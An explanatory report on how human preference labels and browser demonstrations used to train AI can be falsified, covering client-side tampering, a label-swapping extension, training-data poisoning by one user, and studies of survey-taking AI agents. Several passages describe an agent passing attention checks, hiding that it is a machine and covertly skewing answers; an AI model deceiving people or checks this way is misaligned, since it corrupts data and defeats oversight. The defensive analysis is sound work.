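# Protecting human feedback and demonstrations collected in web browsers from manipulation

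## How feedback and demonstrations are collected in a browser and used in training

AI developers train their systems partly on records of human judgments and actions. In a preference label, a person marks which of two or more model outputs is better. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and human actions, such as the screens and clicks of someone booking a flight, that a model learns to imitate. Here, "worker" means anyone who supplies these records, whether a contractor, a crowd worker or an ordinary user of a product. Workers typically use a web browser on a device that the developer neither owns nor controls. That device, together with its browser and other software, is called the client.

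The developer's server receives only what the client sends. A worker can send a false answer, a program on the worker's machine can change a true one, and an outsider can open fifty accounts and answer fifty times. Unless the developer detects the false records, it trains on them. The workforce is large enough to make this a practical worry. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal document that puts the number of contractors on OpenAI's projects at more than ten thousand. To protect the data, a developer must work out what it can justifiably believe about a record when it arrives, which depends on how the record was produced.

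### From a click to a reward model

In a pairwise comparison, one model or two versions of a model generate two responses to a prompt. The server sends the prompt and responses to a web page, which shows the responses side by side. The developer may supply the prompt, but often the worker does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reproduces an early Anthropic interface in which the worker converses with the model and picks between two candidate replies at the bottom of the screen. Some interfaces also have the worker rate how much better the chosen reply is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale with no tie. Lambert notes that even the developers who used eight levels reduced them to a binary choice before training.

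When a worker clicks on the preferred response, the browser sends the choice to the server, which stores a record. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual record as a triple of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. If the server has kept its own copy of the prompt and both responses, the only new information is a single bit recording which response was preferred, and a false bit looks the same as a true one. An odd choice does not prove bad faith, because workers judge under time pressure and with ambiguous instructions, reasonable people may disagree, and a careful worker may still reward a confident answer that is wrong.

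From many such triples the developer fits a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. It is usually a language model with a small extra output layer that produces one number, r. The link between scores and clicks is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge picks A over B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as exp(r) and dividing through by exp(r_A) gives

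P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. If the scores are equal the probability is one half, and if A leads by 2 it is about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the stored choices as probable as possible, by minimising this loss over all the records:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected).

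Suppose the reward model scores A above B by 2. Under the formula, a label that agrees adds about 0.13 to the loss, and a reversed label adds about 2.13. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability the model gave to the stored choice, so it is 0.12 for the agreeing label and 0.88 for the reversed one. A reversed label on an easy pair like this therefore pushes the score difference about seven times as hard as an honest label would. Honest labels push the other way and are normally far more numerous.

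Once the reward model is ready, the developer has the main model generate new responses, scores them with the reward model, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. The worker's click therefore affects the main model indirectly, by changing how the reward model scores responses the worker never saw. The same loss trains reward models for image generators, where the two responses are pictures. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) surveyed fourteen such generators in *The Alignment Illusion* and found that every one released since August 2025 with a public technical report had been trained on preferences.

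Two common methods do not use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs to raise the main model's probability of producing the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a fixed reference model. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) raises or lowers the probability of a single response according to whether a person marked it good or bad, so it needs no pairs and suits feedback from a thumbs-up button.

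### From a browser session to an imitating model

Nearly everything in the record of a demonstration originates on the client. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) argues that AI agents (programs built on a language model that operate a browser and complete tasks by themselves) can usually click and type well enough but go wrong in deciding what to click. Developers want records of human sessions because they contain people's decisions about what to click.

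*MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) describes how demonstrations were collected, from assigning a task to reviewing the recording. A crowd worker received a task, such as finding a certain brand of coffee at a certain shop, broken into an ordered list of subtasks. A Chrome extension logged the worker's clicks, scrolls and keystrokes and took screenshots. The worker ticked off each subtask, wrote a note explaining any that proved impossible, and typed a final answer. A human reviewer then checked that the task was complete and that the screenshots and actions were in order, and sent back any recording that failed to be revised or redone. The extension had trouble synchronizing screenshots with events, so workers had to wait for each page to load and sometimes take the screenshot by hand, and a warning appeared when they moved too fast. Honest records therefore also contain gaps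 and mismatches, which a check for tampering has to tolerate.

Recorders differ in how much they keep. For every step, *WebChain* (Fan, Wan and colleagues, 2026) stores the page structure before and after the action, the action and its screen coordinates, and the position and identifiers of the element that the worker clicked or typed into. It contains 31,725 demonstrations of about ten steps each, from 428 web domains. The Chrome extension described in *TEC* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) saves a replayable copy of each page, timestamped events and the continuous path of the mouse. It leaves out password fields by default.

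AgentNet Tool, released with *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), records work across the whole desktop, not just in the browser. It runs in the background on the worker's own computer and captures screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a structured description of what is on the screen. Workers may review and edit a recording before they submit it, so even a legitimate submission can differ from the raw log.

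One task can produce thousands of low-level events, too many to train on. Software merges consecutive key presses into a string of text, adds up scrolls in the same direction, and keeps only the start and end of a mouse movement. It then pairs each action with a screenshot taken just before it. For a click, Wang and colleagues use a screenshot from before the mouse began to move, because in a later one the pointer is already on the right button and shows where to click.

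What remains is an instruction I followed by alternating screens and actions, s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on. Training a model to reproduce the actions is imitation learning, and its simplest form is behavioural cloning, which minimises

loss = −Σ_i log π(a_i | I, s_0, a_0, …, s_i),

where π(…) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded action a_i, given the instruction and everything up to that point. In practice developers shorten the history: the MolmoWeb model sees the current screenshot and the ten most recent actions. An action to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the action was sensible. A preference label says only that one output beats another, whereas every recorded action is itself the target.

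Developers do filter workers' demonstrations before applying this loss. Wang and colleagues had a language model inspect each step, exclude incorrect or redundant steps from training, and write reasoning for the rest. They needed this processing because training directly on the recorded pairs gave a success rate of only 4.4% on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. Fan and colleagues instead use human records as an answer key for reinforcement learning. The model receives a reward when its action is of the recorded type and its click lands inside the recorded element, so a false position in the record would lead to a reward for the wrong click.

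### Who supplies the records

Large developers buy much of their preference data from vendors, who find and manage the contractors. Lambert describes a small contract as worth about half a million dollars, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and expects the buyer to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published in September, describes a current project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, then rate and critique the replies. Two of the contractors on OpenAI work who spoke to Cox had been working for Mercor, which recruits people for such jobs.

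Crowd platforms draw on a looser pool of workers. MolmoWeb, a recent project with about 36,000 human demonstrations, used crowd workers. Crowd work can overlap with contract work. The company Snorkel AI managed MolmoWeb's workers and checked their recordings, and Wang and colleagues recruited from both crowd platforms and annotation companies.

Ordinary users supply the rest without pay, mostly while using a service for something else. ChatGPT's comparison mode, the example used in *Users as Annotators* (2025), occasionally shows a user two responses to the same query and asks which is better. Visitors to Arena, a public site for comparing models, vote similarly, and other services put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Developers may use these votes to train models or only to evaluate them. Having experts check the votes is impractical at this scale because each user brings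 a different prompt, so someone would have to read every exchange.

### Integrity, authenticity and quality

A developer may want to check a record for integrity, authenticity and quality. Integrity means that the stored choices and clicks are the ones the worker made on the page. Authenticity means that a person did the work. Quality means that the label picks the better output or the demonstration completes the task sensibly. A record can have any one of these properties without the other two, but people easily confuse them because an honest, attentive worker on an uncompromised machine supplies all three.

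If a worker runs a program that clicks the left-hand response in every comparison, the server stores exactly the clicks that took place. The records have integrity, but the labels are worthless because no person judged the responses. When a worker does read both responses and choose the better one, a malicious browser extension could still reverse the choice before it reaches the server. The record would be authentic because a person did the judging, but it would name the worse response.

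Suppose that a worker has an AI agent carry out a task and submits the result as a recording of the worker's own session. The demonstration may be excellent even though no person performed it. Gupta and colleagues collected 2,700 demonstrations from people and 2,700 from an AI agent on the same tasks, and trained a model on each set. The model trained on the agent's demonstrations did better on three tests. On WebVoyager, which uses live websites, it completed 53.0% of the tasks, compared with 35.4% for the model trained on people's demonstrations. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people wander more on unfamiliar sites, and that the agent, which worked from the accessibility tree, took more direct routes.

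Whether a person or an agent produced the data matters less for demonstrations than for preference labels, provided that the developer knows which it is getting. A developer that wants an agent's demonstrations can generate them itself without paying a person's wage. It pays people for demonstrations that agents cannot easily supply, and Fan and colleagues give the example of sites where logins and bot detection stop automated collection. Preference labels are collected to measure human judgement, so a label from a machine, even a sensible one, measures something else.

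### Four adversaries

A worker who cheats for pay wants to earn the money with less effort. This adversary has a genuine account, has no particular wish to change the model, and tries to submit work that looks acceptable. One contractor who was dismissed after using AI told Cox they had needed "a little boost". The resulting errors tend to come from shortcuts, such as choosing the first option, choosing at random, or accepting whatever a chatbot suggests.

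A worker who sabotages the data wants to make the model worse or change it in a particular way. Another contractor told Cox of sometimes picking the worst response on purpose and at other times choosing at random without paying attention, so the same person can be both a saboteur and a careless worker. Deliberate sabotage produces an accurate record of choices a person made, so proving that the device is uncompromised and its user is human would not prevent it.

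In a Sybil attack, one person operates many accounts that appear to belong to different people. An outsider who does this has no contract to lose. Votes and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are the natural target, because opening an account may be free and each extra account gets round a limit on votes per person. An attacker may not need many accounts, though. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that feedback from a single ordinary user could plant false claims in a model.

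Third-party software can falsify a worker's records without the worker knowing. It might be malware or a browser extension installed for an unrelated purpose, and it acts through the account of someone who is doing the job properly. Higher pay or better instructions will not help, because the worker is not at fault. A test question (a task with a known answer mixed in with the real ones) might expose the false records, but the failure would count against the worker.

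## What software on the worker's machine can change

The page on which a worker compares two responses runs as a program on the worker's computer. Once the server has sent the code, whoever controls that computer can read it, edit it, or bypass it and send requests directly to the server. The server receives only network requests, and a request that follows a person's click can be identical, byte for byte, to one from a program that never showed the page.

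Writers on web security have long warned against relying on checks that run in the browser. OWASP's *Unvalidated Input*, a guide from a non-profit organisation for software security, says these checks have "no security benefit whatsoever" because attackers can write their own requests with very simple tools. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes how unexpected input then gets past the client's checks and may enter the application as trusted data.

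The usual remedy is to repeat every check on the server. This works for an online shop, whose server stores the price of each item and can refuse an order that lists the wrong price. The server in a labelling project can likewise confirm that a record names two responses it sent to that worker. But it has nothing to check the worker's opinion against, because that opinion is what the developer is paying to find out.

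### From the page to the request

A preference label depends, in order, on the page's content, the display, the input events, the page's script and the final request. Software on the worker's machine can interfere with each.

The browser turns the code from the server into the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of headings, paragraphs and buttons that scripts can read and edit. Extensions reach the DOM through content scripts. According to Google's Chrome documentation, *Content scripts*, these can read and change the pages a person visits, and an extension can run them before any of the page's own scripts. A malicious extension could therefore delete a paragraph from one response or rewrite the instructions before the worker has read them. In a demonstration task, it could change a product's price so that a worker looking for the cheapest product chooses the wrong one.

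Style rules determine where each element appears on the screen. An extension can add its own rules before Chrome displays the page, and a rule can put the second response on the left without changing the DOM. A script that compared the page's text with the text from the server would then find no difference. Software outside the browser can draw over the browser's window or alter the picture before it reaches the screen, without changing anything inside the page.

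When the worker clicks the mouse, the browser creates a series of events (button down, button up, click) and passes them to the page's script. The World Wide Web Consortium's draft standard *UI Events* (2024) separates trusted events, which come from the browser, from untrusted ones, which a script creates. Most untrusted events have no automatic effect, but an untrusted click still activates a button, so a script can press a button on the worker's behalf. Browser makers keep this exception to support older websites.

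The page's script receives the click, looks up which response belongs to that button, and builds the record. An extension's content scripts normally run in what Google calls an isolated world, where they share the DOM with the page but not its variables. But an extension can also run scripts in the page's own world, where it can replace functions that the page's script depends on. *Intent to Implement and Ship* (Buchanan, 2015) started a discussion among browser engineers in which Boris Zbarsky described how an attacker could replace the function a page uses to register for events, and then feed the page events that never happened.

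Finally, software on the worker's machine can change the request the browser sends. Browsers include developer tools, which let a user inspect the page, run code in it and watch its network traffic. Extensions can get similar powers. Google's *chrome.debugger* describes an interface that lets an extension attach to a tab to instrument its network traffic, debug its scripts and alter its content. A worker can also bypass the page by writing requests by hand.

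Demonstrations are open to more tampering than labels because nearly all of a demonstration's record comes from the client. A tamperer could add a step that never happened and a screenshot to match.

### Which software can do this, and whether the worker knows

| Software | What it can change | Does the worker know of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Content, display and page script; input and network traffic if it has further permissions | Usually knows it is there, often not what it does |
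| User script (a small program, run through an extension, that modifies chosen websites) | Content, display and page script | Yes, though perhaps not everything in the code |
| Developer tools | Anything in the page, and the requests it sends | Yes, the worker operates them |
| Automation driver (a program that controls a browser from outside) | Content, input and navigation | Yes, unless malware starts it |
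| Browser with a built-in AI agent | The choice itself, since the agent can read the page and click | Yes, if the worker gave it the task |
| Malware outside the browser | Everything, including the browser | No |
| Virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) | Display, input, and what the browser can learn about the device | Yes, if the worker set it up |

Whether the worker knows about the software affects which remedies can work. A developer can forbid automation and threaten to dismiss workers who use it, but that rule won't stop malware the worker doesn't know about. Extensions are harder to address because a worker may have installed one deliberately for a purpose unrelated to the job.

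Automation drivers have honest uses. W3C (2017) defines WebDriver, their standard interface, as a remote control for browsers, intended mainly for testing websites. A browser controlled this way can set a flag that the page can read. Shekyan (2017), in *Intent to Implement & Ship*, proposed adding the flag to Chrome so that websites could detect automation in a co-operating browser, and described it as "not a protection from anything". A developer can use the flag to detect some automation, but a determined cheat will use a browser that leaves it unset.

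An ordinary extension can create only untrusted input. Daniel (2023) was building an extension for people who control a browser without a mouse and keyboard, and complained in *Add support for emitting isTrusted=true events from the chrome extension content script* that pages mostly ignored its events. Dave Tapuska, a Chromium developer, replied that the debugger interface could inject input instead. A malicious extension with permission to use that interface could do the same. Rejecting every untrusted event could shut out honest workers who use software like Daniel's because of a disability.

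Browser makers do not promise to protect against software that already controls the computer. Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* explains why its Edge team pays no rewards for reports of local attacks, such as modifying the browser's program file or injecting code into the browser while it runs. Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome and Edge are built, also excludes extensions that a user or malware loads directly onto the machine. Software on the worker's machine can therefore falsify labels even when the browser is fully updated and working as its makers intend.

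An unmodified device does not guarantee honest input. In *Intent to Prototype*, the Chromium developer Wiser (2023) proposed a form of attestation, in which the operating system would certify to websites the environment in which a page runs. Rick Byers, another Chromium developer, pointed out that someone could plug a computer-controlled monitor, keyboard and mouse into a device that passed. Chris Palmer, who had recently left Chromium, objected that extensions and developer tools would defeat the scheme. Palmer also advised defenders to assume that any client may be legitimate and malicious at once, and gave the low price of labour on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site, as an example. This example applies directly to developers who collect labels, since they hire crowd workers themselves.

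### What the standard protections cover

Most web security is designed to protect browser users from hostile websites and network eavesdroppers. A labelling project needs protection from its own workers, or from software they have installed, and the standard tools provide little.

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption used by https addresses, stops anyone between the browser and the server from reading a request or changing it unnoticed. The browser encrypts the request after the page's script has built it, so TLS does not prevent a label from being falsified before then. Workers can also route their traffic through a program on their own machine and set the browser to trust its certificate. The program can then decrypt each request, edit it and encrypt it again.

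The same-origin policy prevents a script on one website from reading the pages of another. Without it, any site open in one tab might be able to read or alter a comparison in another. The policy does not restrict extensions in the same way, because an extension with permission for the labelling site can work inside that site's pages.

A content security policy is a set of rules sent with a page that limits which scripts and other material the browser may load. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026) presents it as a second line of defence in case an attacker plants code in a page, for instance through a badly designed comment box. It also advises browser makers not to let a page's policy interfere with extensions, in which the user's wishes generally take priority over the page author's. Chrome does apply the policy to extension scripts that run in the same JavaScript environment as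 the page's own scripts. But an extension with permission to edit the headers sent with a page can loosen or delete the policy before the browser applies it. Browsers can also report violations to the developer, though W3C warns that an attacker may control what those reports contain.

Some developers obfuscate the page's script, renaming and rearranging the code to make it hard to follow. This slows down anyone trying to work out how the script builds a record, and frequent changes may force an attacker to start again. Obfuscation does much less to protect the display. The worker must be able to read both responses, so other software on the machine can usually find them too. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* describes scrambling the hidden labels in the page's structure as a measure against AI agents, but this leaves the visible text in place.

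The isTrusted flag is true for events that the browser created in response to a user's action and false for events that a script created. It is also true when a program outside the page tells the browser to click, because the browser creates that event itself. Buchanan, who proposed adding the flag to Chrome, wrote that it "does not really convey any kind of security guarantee", and Byers suggested that "isNotDispatchedByScript" would have been a clearer name. Another engineer in the discussion said that on Android the browser could not distinguish programmed input from a finger on the screen.

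The flag is still somewhat useful to a recorder that runs as an extension. The recorder's event handlers sit in an isolated world, which Buchanan describes as a real security boundary, so scripts in the page cannot easily falsify what the handlers read. The recorder can therefore discard clicks generated by page scripts, but it cannot distinguish clicks sent through the debugger interface or an automation driver from the worker's own. The server also cannot confirm the flag's value, because it arrives as another field in the client's request.

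### An extension that swaps the two answers

Suppose the server puts answer A on the left and answer B on the right, and A is better. A browser extension swaps the two texts but leaves the buttons unchanged. The worker sees the better answer on the right and clicks the right-hand button. The page's script still links that button to B, so it records a preference for B. The same thing happens on every comparison. Shuffling the answers between left and right does not help, because the extension swaps them after the shuffle.

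Every label is backwards, but nearly everything the developer might inspect is in order. The click is a trusted event, and TLS protects the request. An identity check would confirm that the right person was at the keyboard. Mouse tracking would show someone who paused over each answer and then moved to a button at a human speed. Attestation might establish that the device and browser are genuine.

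Test questions could expose the problem. Suppose this worker picks the better answer 90% of the time. The swap would reduce the recorded accuracy to 10%, whereas a worker who clicks at random scores about 50%. On a set of ten test questions, the honest worker's recorded score would be zero or one about 74% of the time, and the random clicker's only about 1% of the time. A score that low suggests that something is reversing the answers. A saboteur who always picks the worse answer would get a similarly low score, as would someone who misread the instructions and marks the worse answer, so the score alone does not identify the cause.

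A less greedy extension is harder to catch. If it swaps a random fraction f of the comparisons, the recorded accuracy is

0.9(1 − f) + 0.1f = 0.9 − 0.8f.

If an extension swaps one comparison in ten, the worker scores 82% on the test questions, which looks like slight carelessness. If it swaps half, the score falls to 50%, which looks like random clicking, and the developer would probably dismiss an honest worker. An extension that swaps only the comparisons on one subject does not change the score if no test question covers that subject.

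The developer can also check how often workers agree with each other. Two workers who are each right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, agree on 82% of pairs. If the extension reverses one worker's answers, they agree on 18%. This check requires showing the same pair to several people, which is difficult when users supply their own prompts. Most of the other workers must also have clean machines, because if most of a small pool had the extension, the correct labels would look wrong.

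Other records may contradict the label. Where workers also write critiques, as OpenAI's contractors do on Project Lily, a reviewer could notice that a critique praises the answer labeled as worse. A reviewer could also compare a video of the whole screen, like those AgentNet Tool captures, with what the server sent and see that the answers were in the wrong places. Asking the worker to confirm each choice is a weaker safeguard, because the extension can alter the confirmation page too, and people often fail to notice when their choice has been switched.

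### Extensions that captured AI conversations

Extensions have already misused their access to AI websites on a large scale. In December 2025 security researchers discovered two Chrome extensions that posed as AI assistants and copied people's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats* credits OX Security with the discovery and reports that the extensions imitated a legitimate product. Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) reports that one of them had 600,000 users and carried Google's "Featured" badge. A cautious worker who looked for signs of approval would therefore have found one.

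Microsoft found activity from these extensions in more than 20,000 organisations. Users could at first switch off the data collection, but later updates switched it back on. In some cases, browsers with built-in AI agents downloaded the extensions without the user's explicit approval. An extension could therefore have collected a worker's data even if the worker had switched off collection or never chosen to install it.

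CyberInsider describes another group of extensions, with over 8 million downloads, that had been intercepting prompts and responses on Gemini, Copilot and Grok since July 2025. *Fake AI Chrome Extensions Exposed 260,000 Users, Targeting Gmail* (Underhill, 2026) reports on a campaign of 30 fake AI assistants. These embedded frames in the browser and loaded part of their logic from a remote server, which can let an operator change an extension's behaviour after people have installed it.

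Some well-known products collect the same data openly. Tech Newsday's *Malicious browser extensions are harvesting ChatGPT conversations at massive scale* names Similarweb and Stayfocusd, which gather AI conversations under updated terms of service. Users who have not read those terms may not know about the collection.

A developer could ask workers to remove unneeded extensions before they start. Workers would also have to reload the page, because Chromium warns that an extension's changes to an open page remain after the user uninstalls it. Before the reload, an inspection of the browser would not find the extension, even though its changes were still on the page.

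All the extensions in these reports took data. None of the reports describes a changed preference label or demonstration, and there appears to be no public case of an extension corrupting AI training labels. The extensions' access would have been sufficient to do so, because Chrome's content scripts can change a page as well as read it. The two extensions that OX Security found were active on ChatGPT, where OpenAI sometimes asks users to choose between two responses. The extensions' operators may have lacked a motive, since stolen conversations are valuable to many buyers, while a reversed label is valuable only to someone who wants to influence a particular model.

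The lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has done it. Microsoft's advice for finding the chat-stealing extensions relies largely on their known identifiers and on traffic to their operators' servers. An extension that swaps two answers does not need to contact any outside server, because the page itself sends the false label to the developer.

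## Workers, AI agents and voters who submit false feedback

There is good evidence that paid workers submit false training labels, but no browser extension is known to have corrupted any. For the September 2026 report on OpenAI's contractors, Cox interviewed three people who worked on OpenAI projects. Two said that colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI. One of the three called using AI "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off" and said that, in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught.

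Other contractors review the work and are responsible for catching much of the AI use. They look for repeated words, overused em dashes and tasks finished very quickly. Their written instructions forbid AI detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable, and any use of AI by the reviewers themselves, even Grammarly or machine translation. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern of someone's work and must not explain what made them suspicious, because workers hide AI use more easily once they know what gives it away. Contractors also post examples on Slack and ask each other whether AI wrote them, and one told Cox that the answer is usually yes.

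Mercor told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule. Cox reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals. The interviews show that some contractors cheat this way and that employers catch some of them. The rate of cheating can't be estimated from the interviews, because "tons" is one person's impression and covers only those who were caught.

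A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, sometimes chose the worst output on purpose. This person doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were also rating, but said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse". A reviewer could not detect this by looking for em dashes, because a click contains no text. Nobody appears to have measured how common such sabotage is.

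### Assistance, delegation and unattended accounts

Estimates of AI use vary widely, partly because they count different things. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) separates three cases that research on online surveys often treats as one. In the first, a person uses a language model for help with some answers. In the second, a person gives an AI agent the link to one survey and the agent completes all of it. In the third, agents hold accounts in a survey company's pool of participants and take surveys with no person involved.

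Labelling has equivalents of all three. A worker can paste two responses into a chatbot and ask which is better, or tell a browser agent to complete a queue of tasks. An operator could also try to register software as fifty contractors, but would need fifty identities that pass the vendor's checks, fifty ways to get paid, and a believable work history for each. Researchers have measured AI assistance many times but have only begun to count agents. Nearly all the measurements come from surveys and short writing tasks.

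### How many people use a chatbot for help

The most cited estimate of how often crowd workers submit AI-written text is 33–46%, from the summer of 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and on summaries by ChatGPT, then applied it to the 46 new ones. It marked 15 (33%) as machine-written at a strict threshold and 21 (46%) at a looser one. With so few summaries, the looser estimate could be from 31% to 61%.

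A month later a larger team repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific, a crowd platform aimed at academic researchers, and again estimated that about a third used a language model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, then divided 720 workers among nine versions of the task. Asking people directly not to use a language model, and showing the abstract as an image so that they could not copy it, cut the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%. When asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 workers caught by strict checks, such as impossibly fast completion, admitted using one.

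This work appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025, but its figures are older. The team chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the one-third figure is a poor estimate for other kinds of work.

Later estimates vary more. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), about 34% of participants said they had used AI. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use if someone copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every written answer, or admitted using AI. At least one of these applied to 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on MTurk.

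Both numbers are uncertain. The 8% on Prolific was four people in fifty, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 19%. It also doesn't show a fall from the third found in 2023, because the task and the detection method had both changed. On MTurk, some of those who admitted using AI may have been clicking answers at random, and 20 of the 49 had closely related internet addresses, so they may not have been 49 separate people. Still, the gap between the two platforms is far too large to be chance. Both required an approval rate above 98%, so a high approval rate on MTurk evidently guaranteed very little.

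Xu and Malkin also blocked copy and paste for another 51 people on MTurk. Suspected AI use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were now junk, such as "traffic jam" as an answer to a question about data policy. Seven submissions lacked the keystroke records that the page had collected from everyone in the other versions. Xu and Malkin suspect that these workers, who stood to earn $1.25, had altered or disabled the page's script, possibly with developer tools. If so, this is rare evidence of paid workers tampering with the page itself.

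*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed people who collect data from crowd workers. Of the 100 respondents with experience of free-text tasks, 44 had seen machine-written responses. The paper cautions that the other 56 may have designed their tasks well or may not have noticed such responses. Of the 44, 17 had rejected submissions, often based on little more than writing style.

### An agent that passes attention checks

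The alarm about delegation began with *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), a PNAS paper by a Dartmouth College political scientist who built an agent to take surveys. The agent has two layers. One reads the survey page, converts any images and video into text, and later enters the answers at a human pace. The other is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which chooses answers to fit an invented person's age, education, income and home state, and uses its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent.

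Westwood gave the agent 20 attention checks, 300 times each. Attention checks are questions that anyone who reads them should get right, and survey companies use them much as labelling projects use test questions. The agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. On questions that gave it a chance to reveal that it was a machine, it always gave the human answer. Westwood repeated some of the tasks with nine models, including o4-mini, and most of the others also concealed that they were machines.

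Test questions that catch careless workers in a labelling project may therefore miss AI agents. The attention checks were easy, however, so the result doesn't show how well an agent would do on test questions written for doctors or lawyers.

Westwood also showed that a single added instruction could make the agent favour one political party in its opinions while still reporting its assigned party membership. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls, of about 1,600 respondents each, from the last week of the 2024 US presidential race. So few would have been enough because the race was close.

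Commercial browser agents were less likely to help. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin asked agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity to complete their drone survey, 90 times each. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed some of the surveys but refused in all 30 runs that included a request not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed 7 of its 30 runs with that request. Telling the agents to avoid detection made them more likely to refuse. A worker with an ordinary subscription might therefore have been turned down, at least with those versions. But Westwood's agent also ran on a commercial model, so someone willing to build a tool could get around the refusals.

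Researchers then argued mostly about whether such agents are already in use. Van der Stigchel and colleagues asked in PNAS in 2026 whether online behavioural research would follow the fate of online surveys. Westwood and Frederick replied with an audit of one platform, based on typing speed and pasting. Their title describes AI contamination as "real and substantial".

Rothschild and colleagues disagreed, pointing out that Westwood had given the agent a survey and had not shown that it could open an account, keep up one identity for months, and get past a platform's checks on devices and unusual patterns. They thought the audit's rate was probably inflated because there was no sign that Westwood and Frederick had first used known methods of discouraging AI help. They also complained that Westwood had withheld the agent's code and that the audit came without its questionnaire or analysis.

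Two of these critics have ties to Prolific, which has a great deal at stake. Andrew Gordon works for the company, and David Rothschild used to advise it. They disclosed this in the reply, which PNAS rejected in May 2026 and which they then published themselves. Their point about accounts is still sound, since passing a survey is much easier than being repeatedly invited to take one. Their confidence in the platforms' defences is less well supported. According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, no independent party has validated those defences against a determined attacker.

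### Two attempts to count the agents

Two field studies in 2026 tried to settle the matter by recruiting people from many platforms and testing them. Gordon led the larger one, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which Prolific funded. University researchers conducted the other, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in PNAS in October.

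| | Gordon's team | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 5,200, from 10 platforms | 893, from 7 platforms |
| Main sign of an agent | An automated check of the browser environment | Failing any one of five tests |
| Flagged on MTurk | 11–16% | 41% |
| Flagged on Prolific | At most 1% | 6% |
| Flagged elsewhere | At most 1% | 8.6–19.6% |
| Can outsiders examine the method? | No | Yes |

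Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Gordon's team looked for software operating the browser, using a Prolific tool that had made no errors in its pilot test. Zhang and colleagues used five tests, including a typing test that flags answers entered with very few keystrokes or odd patterns of pasting, so a person who pasted in a chatbot's answer could fail it. They acknowledge that their count may include people who looked up answers or pasted text, and on MTurk the typing test alone flagged 37 of 100 respondents. Their percentages therefore probably include some people who only had help with their answers, along with those who delegated the task.

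Some honest people also fail. Zhang and colleagues gave the survey in person to 211 people whom they knew to be human, and 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. If a share a of respondents are agents, all agents fail, and people fail at that same rate, then the share f that fails is

f = a + 0.024(1 − a), so a = (f − 0.024) / 0.976.

Adjusting for the in-person failure rate gives about 3.7% for Prolific, where 12 of 200 people failed, and about 17.6% for Qualtrics, where 19.6% failed. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was too small to be statistically reliable, but false alarms at the in-person rate cannot explain the Qualtrics result. The true shares may be lower on both platforms, because honest people at home with other tabs open may fail more often than the in-person volunteers, who had research assistants in the room.

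Recruitment matters too. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Gordon's team used participants with high approval ratings, which would tend to exclude accounts that had already been caught. Westwood declined an invitation to join that study, citing Prolific's financial interest, and objected that outsiders could not verify its claims because the company had not released its detector to other researchers. Still, Zhang and colleagues, working separately, also found the lowest rate on Prolific and by far the highest on MTurk.

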